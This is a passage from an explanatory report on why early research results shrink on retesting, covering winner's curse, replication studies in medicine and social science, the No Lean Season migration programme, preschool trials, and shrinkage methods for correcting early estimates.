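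The early trials stood out in about 26 of the 70 meta-analyses (37%). In those, their effect was on average 2.67 times the pooled effect of all the trials, with effects measured in relative terms such as odds ratios. For example, if the pooled odds ratio for recovery were 1.5, the early one would be about 4.

This figure applies only to the meta-analyses where the early trials stood out, so it isn't the average exaggeration in early trials. It also compares those trials with a pool that includes them, not with the later trials alone. The 37% is a share of meta-analyses, although Mayo Clinic's press release about the study, *Early results from clinical trials not all they're cracked up to be*, describes exaggerated results in more than a third of early trials.

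The 2.67 is also subject to the winner's curse. Suppose researchers run 13 tutoring trials of 225 pupils each, with a true gain of 2 points as before. The highest of the 13 estimates will average about 5.3 points. If that trial is one of the first two, those two will average about 3.5 points, or 1.8 times the pooled result, even though early trials are no different from later ones. Part of the 2.67 would therefore appear in any collection of meta-analyses chosen this way.

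The 37% is harder to dismiss, because the first two of 13 trials would include the largest effect only about 15% of the time if it were equally likely to come from any trial. This benchmark is rough because the meta-analyses varied in size and the 37% also includes cases of heterogeneity.

Alahdab and colleagues could not predict which treatments would have exaggerated early results. They found no significant association with trial size, funding, early stopping or blinding, but they had only about 26 cases and could easily have missed a real association.

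### Very large effects

A striking first result should shrink more than an ordinary one. *Empirical Evaluation of Very Large Treatment Effects of Medical Interventions* (Pereira, Horwitz and Ioannidis, 2012) searched the Cochrane database for significant odds ratios of 5 or more. About 10% of the 85,002 comparisons had such a result in the first published trial. The researchers then sampled 250 of these topics for closer study.

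In 90% of cases the effect shrank when the meta-analysis included other trials, and the median odds ratio fell from 11.88 to 4.20. If 20% of untreated patients recover, an odds ratio of 11.88 means that 75% of treated patients recover, and an odds ratio of 4.20 means that 51% do. The smaller effect would still be impressive, but it is probably an overestimate too, because the meta-analysis still includes the extreme first trial.

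Most of these effects came from very small trials. The first trials with very large effects had a median of only 18 events, such as recoveries or deaths. Suppose 15 of 30 treated patients recover, compared with 3 of 30 untreated patients, giving an odds ratio of 9. If 12 treated and 6 untreated patients had recovered instead, the odds ratio would be 2.7.

Pereira and colleagues also sampled 250 topics in which the first trial was unremarkable but a later one had a very large effect. These effects shrank in 98% of cases, and the median odds ratio fell from 10.02 to 2.60. This fall was steeper partly because of how the topics were chosen, since each included at least one less impressive trial, the first. Even so, it suggests that readers should discount an extreme result whenever it appears, not only when it comes first.

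In 46 of the 500 topics, the pooled odds ratio was still very large, with strong evidence behind it, but none of these effects concerned deaths. In the entire database, Pereira and colleagues found only one treatment with a large, well-supported reduction in deaths and no major concerns about the quality of the evidence. The treatment was a machine that adds oxygen to the blood of newborns with severe respiratory failure.

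### Small and large trials of COVID-19 treatments

Researchers can compare small trials with separate large ones, which avoids comparing early trials with a pool that includes them. *The Impact of Study Size on COVID-19 Treatment Outcomes* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026) did this for 25 meta-analyses with 221 randomised trials. On average, the odds ratio in the small trials was 0.85 times that in the large ones. So if the large trials of a drug found no effect, the small ones would typically suggest that it reduced the odds of a bad outcome, usually death, by 15%.

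For small trials published no later than the year of the first large trial, the ratio was 0.81. The confidence intervals for the two ratios overlap almost entirely (0.76 to 0.95 and 0.68 to 0.95), so the difference is only weak evidence that the earliest trials exaggerated benefits more.

The size of the gap depended on the treatment. In 29 small trials, plasma from recovered patients appeared to reduce the odds of death by 22%, but in nine large trials the estimated reduction was 1%. For corticosteroids, small and large trials had very similar results.

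As with magnesium for heart attacks, a preference for significant results is unlikely to explain the overall gap, because only 15 of the 175 small trials had significant results. Weaker methods or other missing trials may have contributed, and Kim and colleagues did rate the large trials higher in quality.

### Insulin in intensive care

Treatments for critically ill patients have a poor record on retesting. Da Costa and colleagues cite a review of studies of interventions, published in leading journals between 1946 and 2016. Later studies contradicted 22% of the findings and replicated only 18%. Most of the others had not been retested. One well-known reversal in this field involved using insulin to control blood sugar.

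In 2001 Greet Van den Berghe and her colleagues published a trial of 1,548 patients, mostly surgical, at one centre in Leuven, Belgium. According to Wiki Journal Club's *Leuven Surgical Trial*, one group received insulin to keep their blood glucose at 80–110 milligrams per decilitre, and the other group's target was 180–200. The trial's report, *Intensive insulin therapy in critically ill patients*, reported reductions of 34% in hospital deaths, 46% in bloodstream infections, and 41% in kidney failure that required dialysis or a similar treatment.

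The next results were mixed. An observational study of 1,600 patients seemed to confirm the benefit (Van den Berghe, 2008). But in 2006 a second Leuven trial tested the treatment on 1,200 patients who were in intensive care for reasons other than surgery. Wiki Journal Club's *Leuven Medical Trial* gives the death rates as 37.3% with intensive insulin and 40.0% without, a relative reduction of about 7% that was not significant. Two multicentre trials stopped early. In one, investigators stopped the insulin treatment because 12.1% of patients developed hypoglycaemia, or dangerously low blood sugar.

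Many professional organisations nevertheless recommended very tight glucose control, according to Dean Chittock, a researcher quoted in Medical Xpress's *New study set to change how critically ill patients are treated* (2009). He helped write up that study, NICE-SUGAR, which randomly assigned more than 6,000 patients to a glucose target of 81–108 or a more moderate one of 180 or less.

The NICE-SUGAR Study Investigators (2009), in *Intensive versus Conventional Glucose Control in Critically Ill Patients*, report that tight glucose control raised the risk of dying within 90 days by 2.6 percentage points, or one extra death for every 38 patients treated. They recommended against the lower glucose target. 2 Minute Medicine, a site that summarises medical studies, gives an odds ratio for death of 1.14 (confidence interval 1.02 to 1.28). The odds of severe hypoglycaemia were nearly 15 times as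 high under tight control.

Chance probably doesn't account for the whole reversal. The reduction in deaths in the first Leuven trial had a p-value of about 0.01. If that trial and NICE-SUGAR had measured the same effect, a gap this wide between their results would arise by chance less than once in 500 pairs of trials. This pair wasn't picked at random, since people remember it because the gap was wide, but the trials also differed in ways that could have affected their results.

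One such difference was the blood glucose target in the comparison groups. Leuven's doctors aimed for 180–200 mg/dL and NICE-SUGAR's for 144–180, according to NEJM Clinician's *Intensive Glucose Control Harms Critically Ill Patients* (2009). The second trial therefore compared tight control with a different, and perhaps better, alternative. The patients differed too, since 63% of those in NICE-SUGAR were medical patients.

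So the Leuven result might have been partly right for its own patients and comparison. NICE-SUGAR shows that a tight target is worse than a moderate one for a broad mix of patients. It doesn't show that very high blood sugar is harmless, or establish why the tight target did harm. The American College of Cardiology's *Normoglycemia in Intensive Care Evaluation–Survival Using Glucose Algorithm Regulation* (2013) lists low glucose levels, the insulin itself and episodes of severe hypoglycaemia as possible causes.

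### Replications in the social and behavioural sciences

The SCORE programme organised its own retests, whereas researchers in medicine mostly have to rely on whichever ones exist. Besides reanalysing old data, it tested 274 claims from 164 papers on new participants or on records that the original authors had not used. The papers came from 54 journals, in fields from economics to education, and most of the claims were not about interventions. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) reports the results.

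The replications gave a significant result in the original direction for 49.3% of the papers. They gave a significant result in the opposite direction for 9.7%, and most of the rest showed no significant effect. (Some papers contributed several claims, so these figures give each paper equal weight.)

The 9.7% is too high to be chance alone, because when the true effect is zero, a test will be significant in the wrong direction only 2.5% of the time. Some of the relationships may really have run the other way in the new setting, or the old and new data may have had different biases.

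The effects also shrank, from a median of 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. Tyner and colleagues measured them as correlations, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. For a treatment tested on two groups of equal size, that would be a fall from about 0.52 standard deviations to 0.20. The effect was smaller in the replication for 80% of the papers.

Some of this decline was inevitable, because SCORE tested only positive results. But when the researchers recorded every result in a subsample of 200 papers, about 90% were significant. SCORE's selection therefore added little to the selection that authors and journals had already made.

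By a rough calculation, a significance threshold could account for about half of the fall from 0.25 to 0.10. The median original study had 206 participants. If the true correlation were 0.10, a study of that size would reach significance about 30% of the time, and its significant estimates would average about 0.18. This treats every study as if it were the median one, so the true share could be quite different. Flexible analysis could account for some of the rest, since SCORE's reanalyses of original data also gave smaller effects.

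The median correlation fell from 0.28 to 0.11 in replications that collected new data, but only from 0.13 to 0.10 in those that used existing records. Both kinds succeeded about equally often (48% and 51%). Tyner and colleagues suggest that the replications with existing records may have had less statistical power and so missed more real effects.

The success rate also depends on how success is defined. Tyner and colleagues applied thirteen measures, and the share of papers that passed ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%. The strictest measure required the original estimate to lie within the replication's confidence interval. The most lenient required only that the original and the replication be significant when pooled, so the original result counted as evidence that it had replicated.

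The tutoring example shows how such measures can conflict. Suppose the first trial, with 225 pupils, found a gain of 5 points. Two other teams repeat it, one with 280 pupils and one with 3,600, and both happen to measure the true gain of 2 points.

| Measure of success | Repeat with 280 pupils | Repeat with 3,600 pupils |
|---|---|---|
| The repeat is significant in the same direction | No | Yes |
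| The first estimate lies within the repeat's confidence interval | Yes | No |
| The repeat's estimate lies within the first trial's confidence interval | Yes | Yes |
| The two trials together are significant | Yes | Yes |

Both repeats are equally accurate, and each fails one test that the other passes.

### Large trials in education

Lortie-Forgues and Inglis (2019) reviewed large education trials that the Education Endowment Foundation and a US government centre had commissioned from independent evaluators. The programmes had small effects on average, and many of the estimates were too imprecise to distinguish a modest benefit from none.

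A low average doesn't show how much any programme's effect shrank. To measure the shrinkage, researchers would have to compare each programme's result with its own earlier one, and some programmes may never have had a promising earlier result. The imprecision matters more here, because with statistical power as low as Simpson estimated for the Education Endowment Foundation's trials, a trial will usually miss significance even if the programme helps.

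### What the figures have in common

All these studies compare one set of results with another, but they chose the first set differently and measured it against different things.

| Study | First results | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Ioannidis | Highly cited claims of benefit | Larger or better-designed studies, or meta-analyses that often include the original |
| da Costa and colleagues | Highly cited studies with a close match | Larger or better-designed studies, or meta-analyses that often include the original |
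| Alahdab and colleagues | First two trials, where they stood out | All the trials, including the first two |
| Pereira and colleagues | Trials with very large effects | All the trials, including the large-effect trial |
| Kim and colleagues | Small COVID-19 trials | Large trials only |
| Tyner and colleagues | Positive claims from selected journals | New tests only |

Comparing the first result with an average that includes it makes the shrinkage look smaller. Suppose the first tutoring trial finds a gain of 5 points and three more trials of the same size average 2. The first estimate is 2.5 times the average of the later trials but only 1.8 times the average of all four. Da Costa and colleagues recalculated their results without the original studies where they could, and found little change.

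The choice of first results matters more. Pereira and colleagues started from extreme effects, which should shrink a great deal, while most of da Costa and colleagues' studies were well-known randomised trials, whose effects should shrink less. A doctor can't use either figure to work out how much to discount a typical first trial.

The size of the drop also depends on the scale used. A correlation that falls from 0.25 to 0.10 has shrunk by about 60%. For the same results, Tyner and colleagues report a fall of 82% in the squared correlation, which is the share of the variation in one thing that the other accounts for. Neither percentage is comparable with a change in odds ratios.

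For the same reasons, we can't conclude from the 87% and 49% success rates that medicine is more reliable than social science. The medical figure covers 15 famous studies that someone chose to retest and whose retests were published. SCORE sampled papers at random from its chosen journals and counted every completed attempt, although it could replicate only those for which it found a willing team and enough resources. The academic and government nudge trials tested different nudges, so the gap between their results doesn't measure shrinkage on retesting.

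The studies support a rough ordering. Small trials, extreme results and results from studies without random allocation tend to hold up worst, while large randomised trials hold up best. How much to discount a particular first result remains uncertain.

### Why "failed to replicate" differs from "does not work"

A failed replication usually means that the second result was not significant, which can happen even if the effect is real. SCORE's replications had a median power of 99.6% to detect effects as large as the original ones, but a replication with the median sample of 545 participants will miss a true correlation of 0.10 about 35% of the time.

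The second study may also have tested something slightly different, as NICE-SUGAR did by using another comparison group. Tyner and colleagues add that a replication can fail because of mistakes in carrying it out, or because the effect depends on an unrecognised feature of the original setting.

A successful replication doesn't prove that an intervention works, because repeating a study reduces the role of chance but doesn't remove any bias that both studies share. For example, if women who take hormones tend to be healthier to begin with, a second observational study could find the same misleading benefit as the first.

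To conclude that an intervention doesn't work, a decision maker needs a confidence interval that rules out any benefit large enough to matter. NICE-SUGAR met this standard, because its whole interval for deaths was on the side of harm. Many failed replications don't meet it. In the tutoring example, the repeat with 280 pupils was not statistically significant, but its interval ran from a loss of 1.5 points to a gain of 5.5, so tutoring could still be well worth paying for. The repeat with 3,600 pupils clearly succeeded, with an interval from 1.0 to just under 3.0. But a school authority that needs a gain of at least 3 points to justify the cost should turn tutoring down based on this larger repeat, because only its interval excludes a gain that large.

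## When the effect itself weakens

In the tutoring examples so far, the true gain stayed the same, so estimates fell only because of selection or chance. But the true gain may fall too. Schools might get better at teaching reading, leaving less for tutors to add, or a tutoring company might expand faster than it can train its staff. A later trial would then show a smaller gain even if the first estimate had been exactly right.

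### Four kinds of decline

Protzko and Schooler sort declines into four types according to what was true when the first study took place. Each type should produce a different pattern in a series of trials.

| At the time of the first study | First independent test | Later tests |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | Falls to about zero | Stay near zero |
| A real effect, overestimated | Falls to a lower level | Stay at that level |
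| A real effect that needs certain conditions | Falls if the conditions are missing | Recover if researchers restore the conditions |
| A real effect that then weakens | Little change if the test comes soon | Keep falling |

Selection should therefore produce one drop followed by level results, provided that nobody selects the later ones. This pattern is visible only when each year's results are examined separately. In the earlier example of time-lag bias, the trials published in each of the first four years averaged 5, 2, 2 and 2 points, but the pooled estimate fell gradually from 5 towards 2, as if the effect were weakening.

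The drop can come later if the retests share a flaw with the original study. In facilitated communication, a helper guided a nonspeaking patient's hand over a keyboard, and the patient seemed to type messages. The effect vanished when researchers showed the patient and the helper different pictures, because the typed answers matched the helper's picture. Repeating the original procedure would have kept producing the false result.

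When an effect depends on conditions that nobody specified, it can appear to decline steadily if researchers gradually move away from the original set-up. Protzko and Schooler give the example of timolol, a glaucoma drug whose measured benefit shrank over the years. Later trials enrolled patients with milder disease, who had less room to improve. The drug may have worked as well as ever for patients like those in the first trials.

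One of their examples of true weakening is research on parasites that change their hosts' behaviour, such as tapeworms that make brine shrimp swim near the surface, where birds eat them. The reported changes in behaviour became smaller over time, although sample sizes stayed the same. Every study reported a statistically significant result, which might be a sign of publication bias. But with sample sizes unchanged, a constant bias would inflate early and late estimates equally, so it wouldn't produce a decline.

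Schooler thinks selection does not easily explain declines in general, because nearly all the declines in the review were gradual. He cites Jennions and Møller's analysis of 44 meta-analyses in ecology and evolutionary biology, which found a gradual decline even after allowing for the larger samples in later studies.

However, selection can also produce a gradual decline if it weakens slowly. Protzko and Schooler note that researchers excited by a new finding tend to reject null results at first, so inflation may fade as the excitement does. Averaging across topics can also make sudden drops look gradual. Suppose three effects each fall from 5 points to 2, one after its first study, one after its third and one after its fifth. The average will go from 5 to 4 to 3 to 2, although none of the effects declined gradually.

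Schooler also considers a much stranger possibility, that observing an effect repeatedly may weaken it. Protzko doubts this. He suspects that some effects fall and others rise by chance, and that researchers pay attention to the falls because they are more intriguing. The ordinary explanations seem far more likely, though they are hard to tell apart.

### Paying for seasonal migration in Bangladesh

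In northern Bangladesh, many poor families go hungry in the months before the main harvest, when farm work is scarce and food is expensive. *Under-investment in a Profitable Technology* (Bryan, Chowdhury and Mobarak, 2014) tested whether $8.50, enough for a bus ticket and a few days' food, would help someone from each household find work elsewhere. According to VoxDev's *The path to scale* (2017), the offer raised the share of households sending a migrant from 36% to 58%. Spending rose by 30–35%, and people ate 550–700 more calories a day. One and three years later, with no further payment, the households offered the money were still 8–10 percentage points more likely to send a migrant than the control group.

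The charity Evidence Action turned the idea into a programme called No Lean Season and kept testing it as it grew. *Delegation Risk and Implementation at Scale*, a preliminary paper by Mitchell, Mobarak and colleagues (2023), compares the results in the two districts where the trials began.

| Trial | Eligible households offered money in each village | Increase in households sending a migrant |
|---|---|---|
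| 2008 | About 14% | 18–22 points, depending on the model |
| 2014, fewer offers | 14% | 25 points |
| 2014, more offers | 70% | 40 points |
| 2017 | All | 4 points (not significant) |
| 2018 | All | 12 points |

The table leaves out a trial from 2013 that was never published. According to GiveWell's *Update on No Lean Season's top charity status*, the programme failed to increase migration that year, possibly because of political violence. GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors, knew about this trial when it named No Lean Season a top charity in 2017.

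The 2017 trial was the first at scale, with about 158,000 eligible households. *No Lean Season 2017 summary of results* (Bryan, Mobarak and colleagues, 2018) found no evidence that the programme affected migration, food or income. Across the whole programme area, the estimated increase in migration was 0.9 points, with a standard error of 3.6. The confidence interval, about −6 to 8 points, excludes the effects found in 2008 and 2014.

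The winner's curse, in its usual form, explains very little of this fall. The 2008 estimate was about six standard errors from zero and the highest 2014 estimate was about 13, so a significance threshold would hardly have inflated either. The 2014 effects were also larger than the first one, whereas selection would tend to make later estimates smaller.

Selection can also favour years and places where a programme really does work unusually well. GiveWell based its forecast on the 2014 villages with more offers because they most resembled the planned programme, but those villages also had the highest migration rate in any of the three trials. GiveWell allowed for this by expecting 80% of the increase in migration seen there, or about 32 percentage points. After the 2017 trial, it lowered the figure to 40%, or about 16 points.

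Bryan and colleagues suggested several explanations for the 2017 result. Loan officers might have focused on people who would have migrated anyway, or some borrowers might have claimed to migrate without going. Severe flooding disrupted the programme that year. Rural Bangladesh might also have changed since 2008, migrants might have been competing with each other for jobs, or the pilot villages might have been unusually receptive. They warned that they had thought of all these explanations after seeing the results, and that the evidence for them was weak.

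Evidence Action favoured poor implementation as the explanation. It changed the programme and began another large trial in 2018, but closed the programme before that trial reported. *We're Shutting Down No Lean Season, Our Seasonal Migration Program* gives two reasons for the closure. The 2017 result was one, and the other was that Evidence Action had dropped its local partner over allegations of an attempted bribe, which an independent investigation could not corroborate. Rebuilding might have taken one to two years, and the charity thought it could do more good elsewhere. It stressed that it was not saying migration subsidies don't work. GiveWell reports that losing the partner was the deciding factor, so the closure is weaker evidence against the subsidies than it might seem.

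The 2018 trial found a 12-point increase in the original districts, which is not significantly different from the 2008 result. It found no increase in the six districts added later, although households there looked similar in the recorded data.

Mitchell and colleagues attribute most of the decline in the original districts to the loan officers. In the pilots, researchers or closely supervised staff reached every household. At scale, officers had far more households to cover and were judged by how many loans they made. The Economist's *More is less* reports that many officers seem to have had a target of 450 migrants each. The easiest way to meet such a target is to lend to people who already plan to travel, but a loan changes little for them.

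In 2018, after Evidence Action dropped the explicit targets, only about half of eligible households remembered being offered a loan. Households that were most likely to migrate anyway were also the most likely to remember an offer. Mitchell and colleagues estimate that officers put nearly twice as much effort into households that would have migrated without a loan as into those that needed one to migrate.

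This evidence is only suggestive. People who took a loan are more likely to remember the offer than people who ignored it, so memory is an imperfect measure of effort. Mitchell and colleagues also calculated the levels of effort that would reproduce the 2018 results, which shows that poor targeting could explain the decline but not that it did.

They have better evidence against some of the other explanations. To check whether the population had changed, they applied the 2008 results to the kinds of households in the 2018 trial. This predicted an increase of 21.9 points, barely below the original. Unusually heavy rain seemed to reduce the effect by only about 3 points. Villages without loans inside areas that had them sent, if anything, slightly more migrants than other villages, so crowding out seems unlikely, although the first analysis of the 2017 data had hinted at the opposite. Unmeasured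 changes could still have contributed.

If Mitchell and colleagues are right, No Lean Season is mainly a case of an unspecified condition, because the loans needed close supervision to reach the right households and the pilots had provided it without anyone listing it as a requirement. *Lessons learned from a scaleup of a seasonal migration RCT in Bangladesh* (Bryan, Mobarak and colleagues, 2019) argues more generally that administration can limit a programme's effect at scale even if the service itself barely changes.

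The problem would not have been visible in the programme's own records, because the share of eligible households that migrated with a loan barely changed, from 42% in 2008 to 41% in 2018. Only the control group showed that many of the 2018 migrants would have gone anyway.

The Economist describes a similar case in Kenya, where a charity had found that hiring teachers on fixed-term contracts improved test scores. When the government expanded the scheme, a political backlash led it to promise those teachers union representation similar to that of ordinary teachers. An evaluation found that the expanded scheme had no effect, perhaps because the contracts no longer gave teachers the same incentives.

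### Preschool from Perry to Tennessee

A measured effect can also shrink because the comparison group is doing better. In the early 1960s, the Perry Preschool study in Ypsilanti, Michigan, assigned poor children, largely at random, to a preschool with trained teachers and regular home visits or to no preschool. The preschool group's IQ gains faded within a few years, but as adults they earned more and committed fewer crimes than the comparison group.

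Nearly half a century later, Mark Lipsey, Dale Farran and their colleagues studied Tennessee's public preschool programme, using lotteries at schools with more applicants than places. Children who won a place started kindergarten ahead of those who didn't. Their advantage soon disappeared, and by sixth grade they had lower test scores and more disciplinary problems than the other children.

Most of the comparison children in the Perry study stayed at home because they had few alternatives. Head Start, the federal preschool programme for poor children, didn't yet exist. In Tennessee, some of the comparison children went to Head Start or private centres. Home life may also have changed between the two studies.

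Suppose a preschool raises test scores by 10 points compared with staying at home, and other centres raise them by 8. If all the comparison children stay at home, a trial will find a benefit of 10 points. If half of them attend other centres, it will find a benefit of 6, even though the preschool teaches just as well. Both estimates are correct. The first is relevant to a family with no other option, and the second to a state that already has many preschools.

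But better alternatives can't fully explain a negative result. The result is negative only if the alternatives, on average, do more for children than the programme does. That could happen if the other centres or home care were very good, or if the programme did harm, for example by putting children off school. A large state programme may also be worse than a small one run by its designers. The later results in Tennessee suggest that something besides the comparison group had changed, but comparing the two studies can't show what.

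Selection probably explains some of the contrast too. Perry was a small study that became famous because of its results, so a history of preschool that begins with Perry begins with an estimate that is likely to be too high. The programmes, the children and the outcomes also differed, so two studies can't show that the effect of preschool has steadily declined.

### How common are declines?

Individual histories can't show how often effects decline, because people tend to write about the striking cases. Several groups have therefore looked for declines in large collections of meta-analyses.

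In 2017 Fanelli and colleagues reported that, across many scientific disciplines, early studies tended to overestimate effects, as did small and highly cited ones. But the biases were fairly small on average and varied widely between fields. In 2019 Pietschnig and colleagues found a stronger pattern in intelligence research, where effects fell more often than they rose after the first study. In 2022 Costello and Fox concluded that declines are rare in ecology.

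These researchers disagree partly because they did not all count the same thing. If ten tutoring trials appear in random order and the highest estimate comes first, the later results will be lower just by chance. Costello and Fox argue that most apparent trends in ecology are no stronger than a random order would produce. Pietschnig and colleagues instead compared first studies with later evidence and checked whether estimates fell more often than they rose. A random order should produce about as many falls as rises, so it doesn't easily explain the excess of falls in intelligence research.

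Analysts who look for a steady trend can also miss the kind of decline that selection causes. Suppose the first of 20 tutoring trials finds a gain of 5 points and the other 19 each find 2. The first result is badly inflated, and comparing it with the rest shows a large decline. But a straight line fitted to the whole series falls by only about 0.04 points per trial, so an analyst who relies on the slope may report almost no decline.

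Psychologists who study intelligence often measure the same relationship repeatedly with similar tests, while ecologists work with many species and habitats. The true effects in ecology can vary so much that the variation hides any inflation in the first study. Protzko and Schooler describe a theory about how plants respond to being eaten that seemed to weaken over time. It still held for Scots pine, the most common plant in the early studies, but not for all the species researchers tested later.

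The result for ecology and the gradual decline that Jennions and Møller reported in the same field could both be right, though they seem to conflict. A small average decline across many topics may be detectable even if very few topics show a clear decline of their own. The two analyses also covered different studies.

Some effects grow over time. Protzko and Schooler mention chemotherapy for a common type of lung cancer, which has become more effective. A collection of meta-analyses can therefore contain real declines and real improvements that partly cancel out, so a small average trend doesn't mean individual effects are stable.

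### A study of new effects and its retraction

These causes are hard to separate by looking back at published studies, because nobody knows how many results are missing. Protzko and Schooler described a project that would avoid this problem by following effects from their discovery. Teams at four universities would look for new effects with large samples, document everything they did, and then repeat each other's studies. They would run each study in two identical blocks, one after the other, to see whether the timing made a difference. The Fetzer Franklin Fund paid for the project.

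In 2023 Protzko and colleagues published the results in *Nature Human Behaviour*, claiming that newly discovered effects replicated at a high rate and attributing this to rigorous methods such as large samples and preregistration. If that were right, careful researchers could largely avoid the declines described in this report.

The journal retracted the paper in 2024. The authors had said they preregistered their analyses, but they had not preregistered the one behind the paper's main claim. Critics also pointed out that the project originally set out to study the decline effect, including Schooler's idea about observation, and that the paper did not make this clear. The journal was concerned that the authors had chosen outcomes and analyses after seeing the data. The authors accepted that their statement about preregistration was wrong but disputed the other concerns.

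The problem is flexible analysis across the whole project, and the retraction doesn't mean that the effects failed to replicate. The team could have chosen as its main result how often effects replicated, how much they shrank or whether they changed from one block to the next. That choice could make the findings look better even if each experiment was sound. The project also had no comparison group of teams using ordinary methods, so the paper can't show that rigorous methods caused the high replication rate.

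### Data that would separate the explanations

To distinguish selection from a real weakening of the effect, researchers need a complete list of trials, including unpublished ones such as the 2013 migration trial. They should then set aside the result that drew interest to the intervention and look at the trials that followed. If those trials were published regardless of what they found, and their results are lower than the first but steady, selection is the likely explanation. If the results keep falling from one trial to the next, something else is probably changing.

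To find out whether the effect itself is weakening, researchers need to make later trials as similar as possible to earlier ones. Protzko and Schooler recommend keeping the procedure, sample size, population and analysis the same. Even then, the true effect can change, for example because the comparison group has better alternatives. Researchers should therefore report the results for the treatment and comparison groups separately, along with the difference between them. If tutored pupils score as well as before but untutored pupils have caught up, the effect has shrunk without the tutoring getting worse.

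Such a series would have to be large to detect a decline. Suppose that after a first tutoring trial, researchers run one trial a year for nine years while the true gain falls steadily from 2.8 points to 1.2. They would have only about a 12% chance of detecting the decline with 225 pupils in each trial, and about an 87% chance with 3,600 in each, which would require more than 32,000 pupils in total.

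Researchers can test some explanations faster by varying the suspected cause within one trial. Evidence Action could have randomly assigned some branches to deliver loans with the close supervision used in the pilots, and others to use the large-scale system. If the supervised branches had matched the earlier results, delivery would have been the problem. If both groups had found small effects, the more likely cause would have been a change in the region or something unusual about the pilots. For preschool, researchers could estimate the effect separately for children who would otherwise have stayed at home and for those who would have gone to another centre. A benefit that remained large for the first group would suggest that better alternatives had shrunk the average. Harm in both groups would suggest that the programme itself was the cause.

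## Correcting early estimates

A school authority that picks the reading programme with the best trial result out of ten can expect about half the gain that the trial reported. If it knows how much the programmes' effects differ and how noisy the trials are, it can calculate the expected gain before spending any money. The usual method is **shrinkage**, which moves each estimate towards the average of comparable estimates, and moves noisier estimates further.

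### The formula for shrinkage

Suppose again that m is the average true gain, τ is the standard deviation of the true gains, and a trial with standard error s gives an estimate of b. The corrected estimate is:

corrected estimate = m + w × (b − m)

A weight of w = 1 takes the trial at face value, and w = 0 ignores it. Any weight in between causes two errors. It removes a share 1 − w of the programme's real distance from the average, and it keeps a share w of the chance error. These errors are unrelated, so their squares add up:

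average squared error = (1 − w)² × τ² + w² × s²

This is smallest when (1 − w) × τ² = w × s², which gives:

w = τ² / (τ² + s²)

If the true gains and the chance errors both follow bell curves, the corrected estimate is also the average true gain of all programmes with the same early estimate.

For the ten reading programmes, m is 2 points, τ is 1 and s is 2, so the weight is 1/5. Shrinkage reduces the winner's estimate from 5.4 points to 2 + 0.2 × 3.4, or about 2.7, which is the winner's true benefit on average. It also cuts the typical error of an estimate from 2 points to 0.9. But an authority that ignored the trials and guessed 2 points for every programme would have a typical error of only 1 point, so one small trial adds little to what the authority already knew.

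If all the trials are equally reliable, the correction moves every estimate the same fraction of the way towards the same average, so the ranking stays the same. The ranking can change when some trials are more reliable than others. In titotal's simulation of charities, the formula gives estimates a weight of 0.8 for charities with solid evidence and 0.2 for speculative ones. With an assumed average of zero, an estimate of 250 lives saved shrinks to 200 for a charity with solid evidence, and a speculative charity would need an estimate of 1,000 to match it. Choosing between the top charity of each kind was right about 30% of the time using the raw estimates and about 75% using the corrected ones.

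The formula doesn't include the number of programmes the authority compared. Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* that shrinkage needs no further adjustment for selection when a company tests many different product changes and launches those that do well. But shrinkage isn't enough if the company tests one change many times and reports only the successes.

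Suppose ten teams test the same reading programme and the authority sees only the highest estimate. That estimate will average about 5.1 points, and the formula will shrink it to 2.6. But nobody selected the programme for its merit, so its true gain still averages 2 points.

### Finding comparable trials

In practice, the authority has to estimate τ. It can take the variance of the ten estimates and subtract the part due to chance, but ten trials are far too few for this. Nearly two times in five, the estimates would vary less than expected from chance alone, which would suggest that the programmes don't differ at all.

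A larger collection of trials solves this problem. In *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage*, van Zwet, Schwab and Senn use their Cochrane data to correct the estimates from single medical trials. They multiply a trial's standard error by the average signal-to-noise ratio of trials with the same z-value. According to their fitted curves, an estimate that just reaches significance keeps about 63% of its size, while one eight standard errors from zero keeps about 96%.

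One example is ANDROMEDA-SHOCK, a trial of two ways to guide the treatment of patients in shock. The hazard ratio, which is the death rate under the new approach divided by the rate under the other, was 0.75. The confidence interval ran from 0.55 to 1.02, so the result narrowly missed statistical significance, and the investigators concluded that the new approach did not reduce deaths. After shrinkage, the ratio is 0.84, with an interval from 0.62 to 1.07, according to a passage that a reader quotes under Gelman's blog post *Bayesians moving from defense to offense* (2023). Correcting for the winner's curse therefore lowers the estimated reduction in the death rate from 25% to 16%, but that estimate is still more favorable to the new approach than the investigators' conclusion was.

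Ideally, researchers would test such corrections by using early trials to predict later ones. *Meta-analysis with a single study* (van Zwet, Wiȩcek and Gelman, 2025) did something close to this with 18,368 trials from 1,635 Cochrane meta-analyses. It used each trial on its own to estimate a treatment's average effect across similar trials, roughly in standard deviations, and used a simulated copy of the database to measure the errors in these estimates.

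| | Unadjusted | Shrunk |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error, all trials | 0.53 | 0.35 |
| Typical error, significant trials | 0.72 | 0.38 |
| Average overstatement of size, significant trials | 0.41 | −0.03 |
| 95% intervals that contain the average effect, significant trials | 63% | 94% |

Across all trials, shrinkage improves the estimates more than doubling the sample size would. The researchers then compared each real trial with the pooled result of the other trials of the same treatment, whether earlier or later. Shrinkage reduced the average squared error by 0.19, slightly more than the 0.16 in the simulation. But this comparison can't detect publication bias that affects all the trials of a treatment.

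Shrinkage also improves accuracy only on average. Unadjusted estimates were more accurate for treatments with large true effects, because shrinkage assumes that such effects are rare. A commenter on *Bayesians moving from defense to offense* objects that shrinkage adjusts the estimate from a carefully designed study based on weaker ones. Van Zwet replies that he may not be convinced that the study is better, and that treating it like any other is often a reasonable start. The commenter would also require analysts to preregister which studies they consider comparable. This seems wise, since an analyst could otherwise choose the studies that give the most convenient answer.

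Technology companies can correct their estimates more easily because they run many similar experiments. In *Improving Treatment Effect Estimators Through Experiment Splitting*, Coey and Cunningham split each of 226 tests of Facebook's News Feed into two parts. They learned how much to shrink the estimates by using one part to predict the other. Their predictions had a 44% lower mean squared error than the unadjusted estimates.

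Mudd and colleagues, who work at Meta, worry that ordinary shrinkage can reduce the estimate of a real breakthrough too much. In their version, the assumed spread of true effects grows with the estimate, so very large estimates barely shrink. For example, if true effects are assumed to have an average of zero and a spread of 1, and the standard error is 2, ordinary shrinkage reduces an estimate of 20 to 4, while theirs leaves it above 19. Their method preserves very large estimates whether they come from real successes or from errors, such as a mistake in recording the data.

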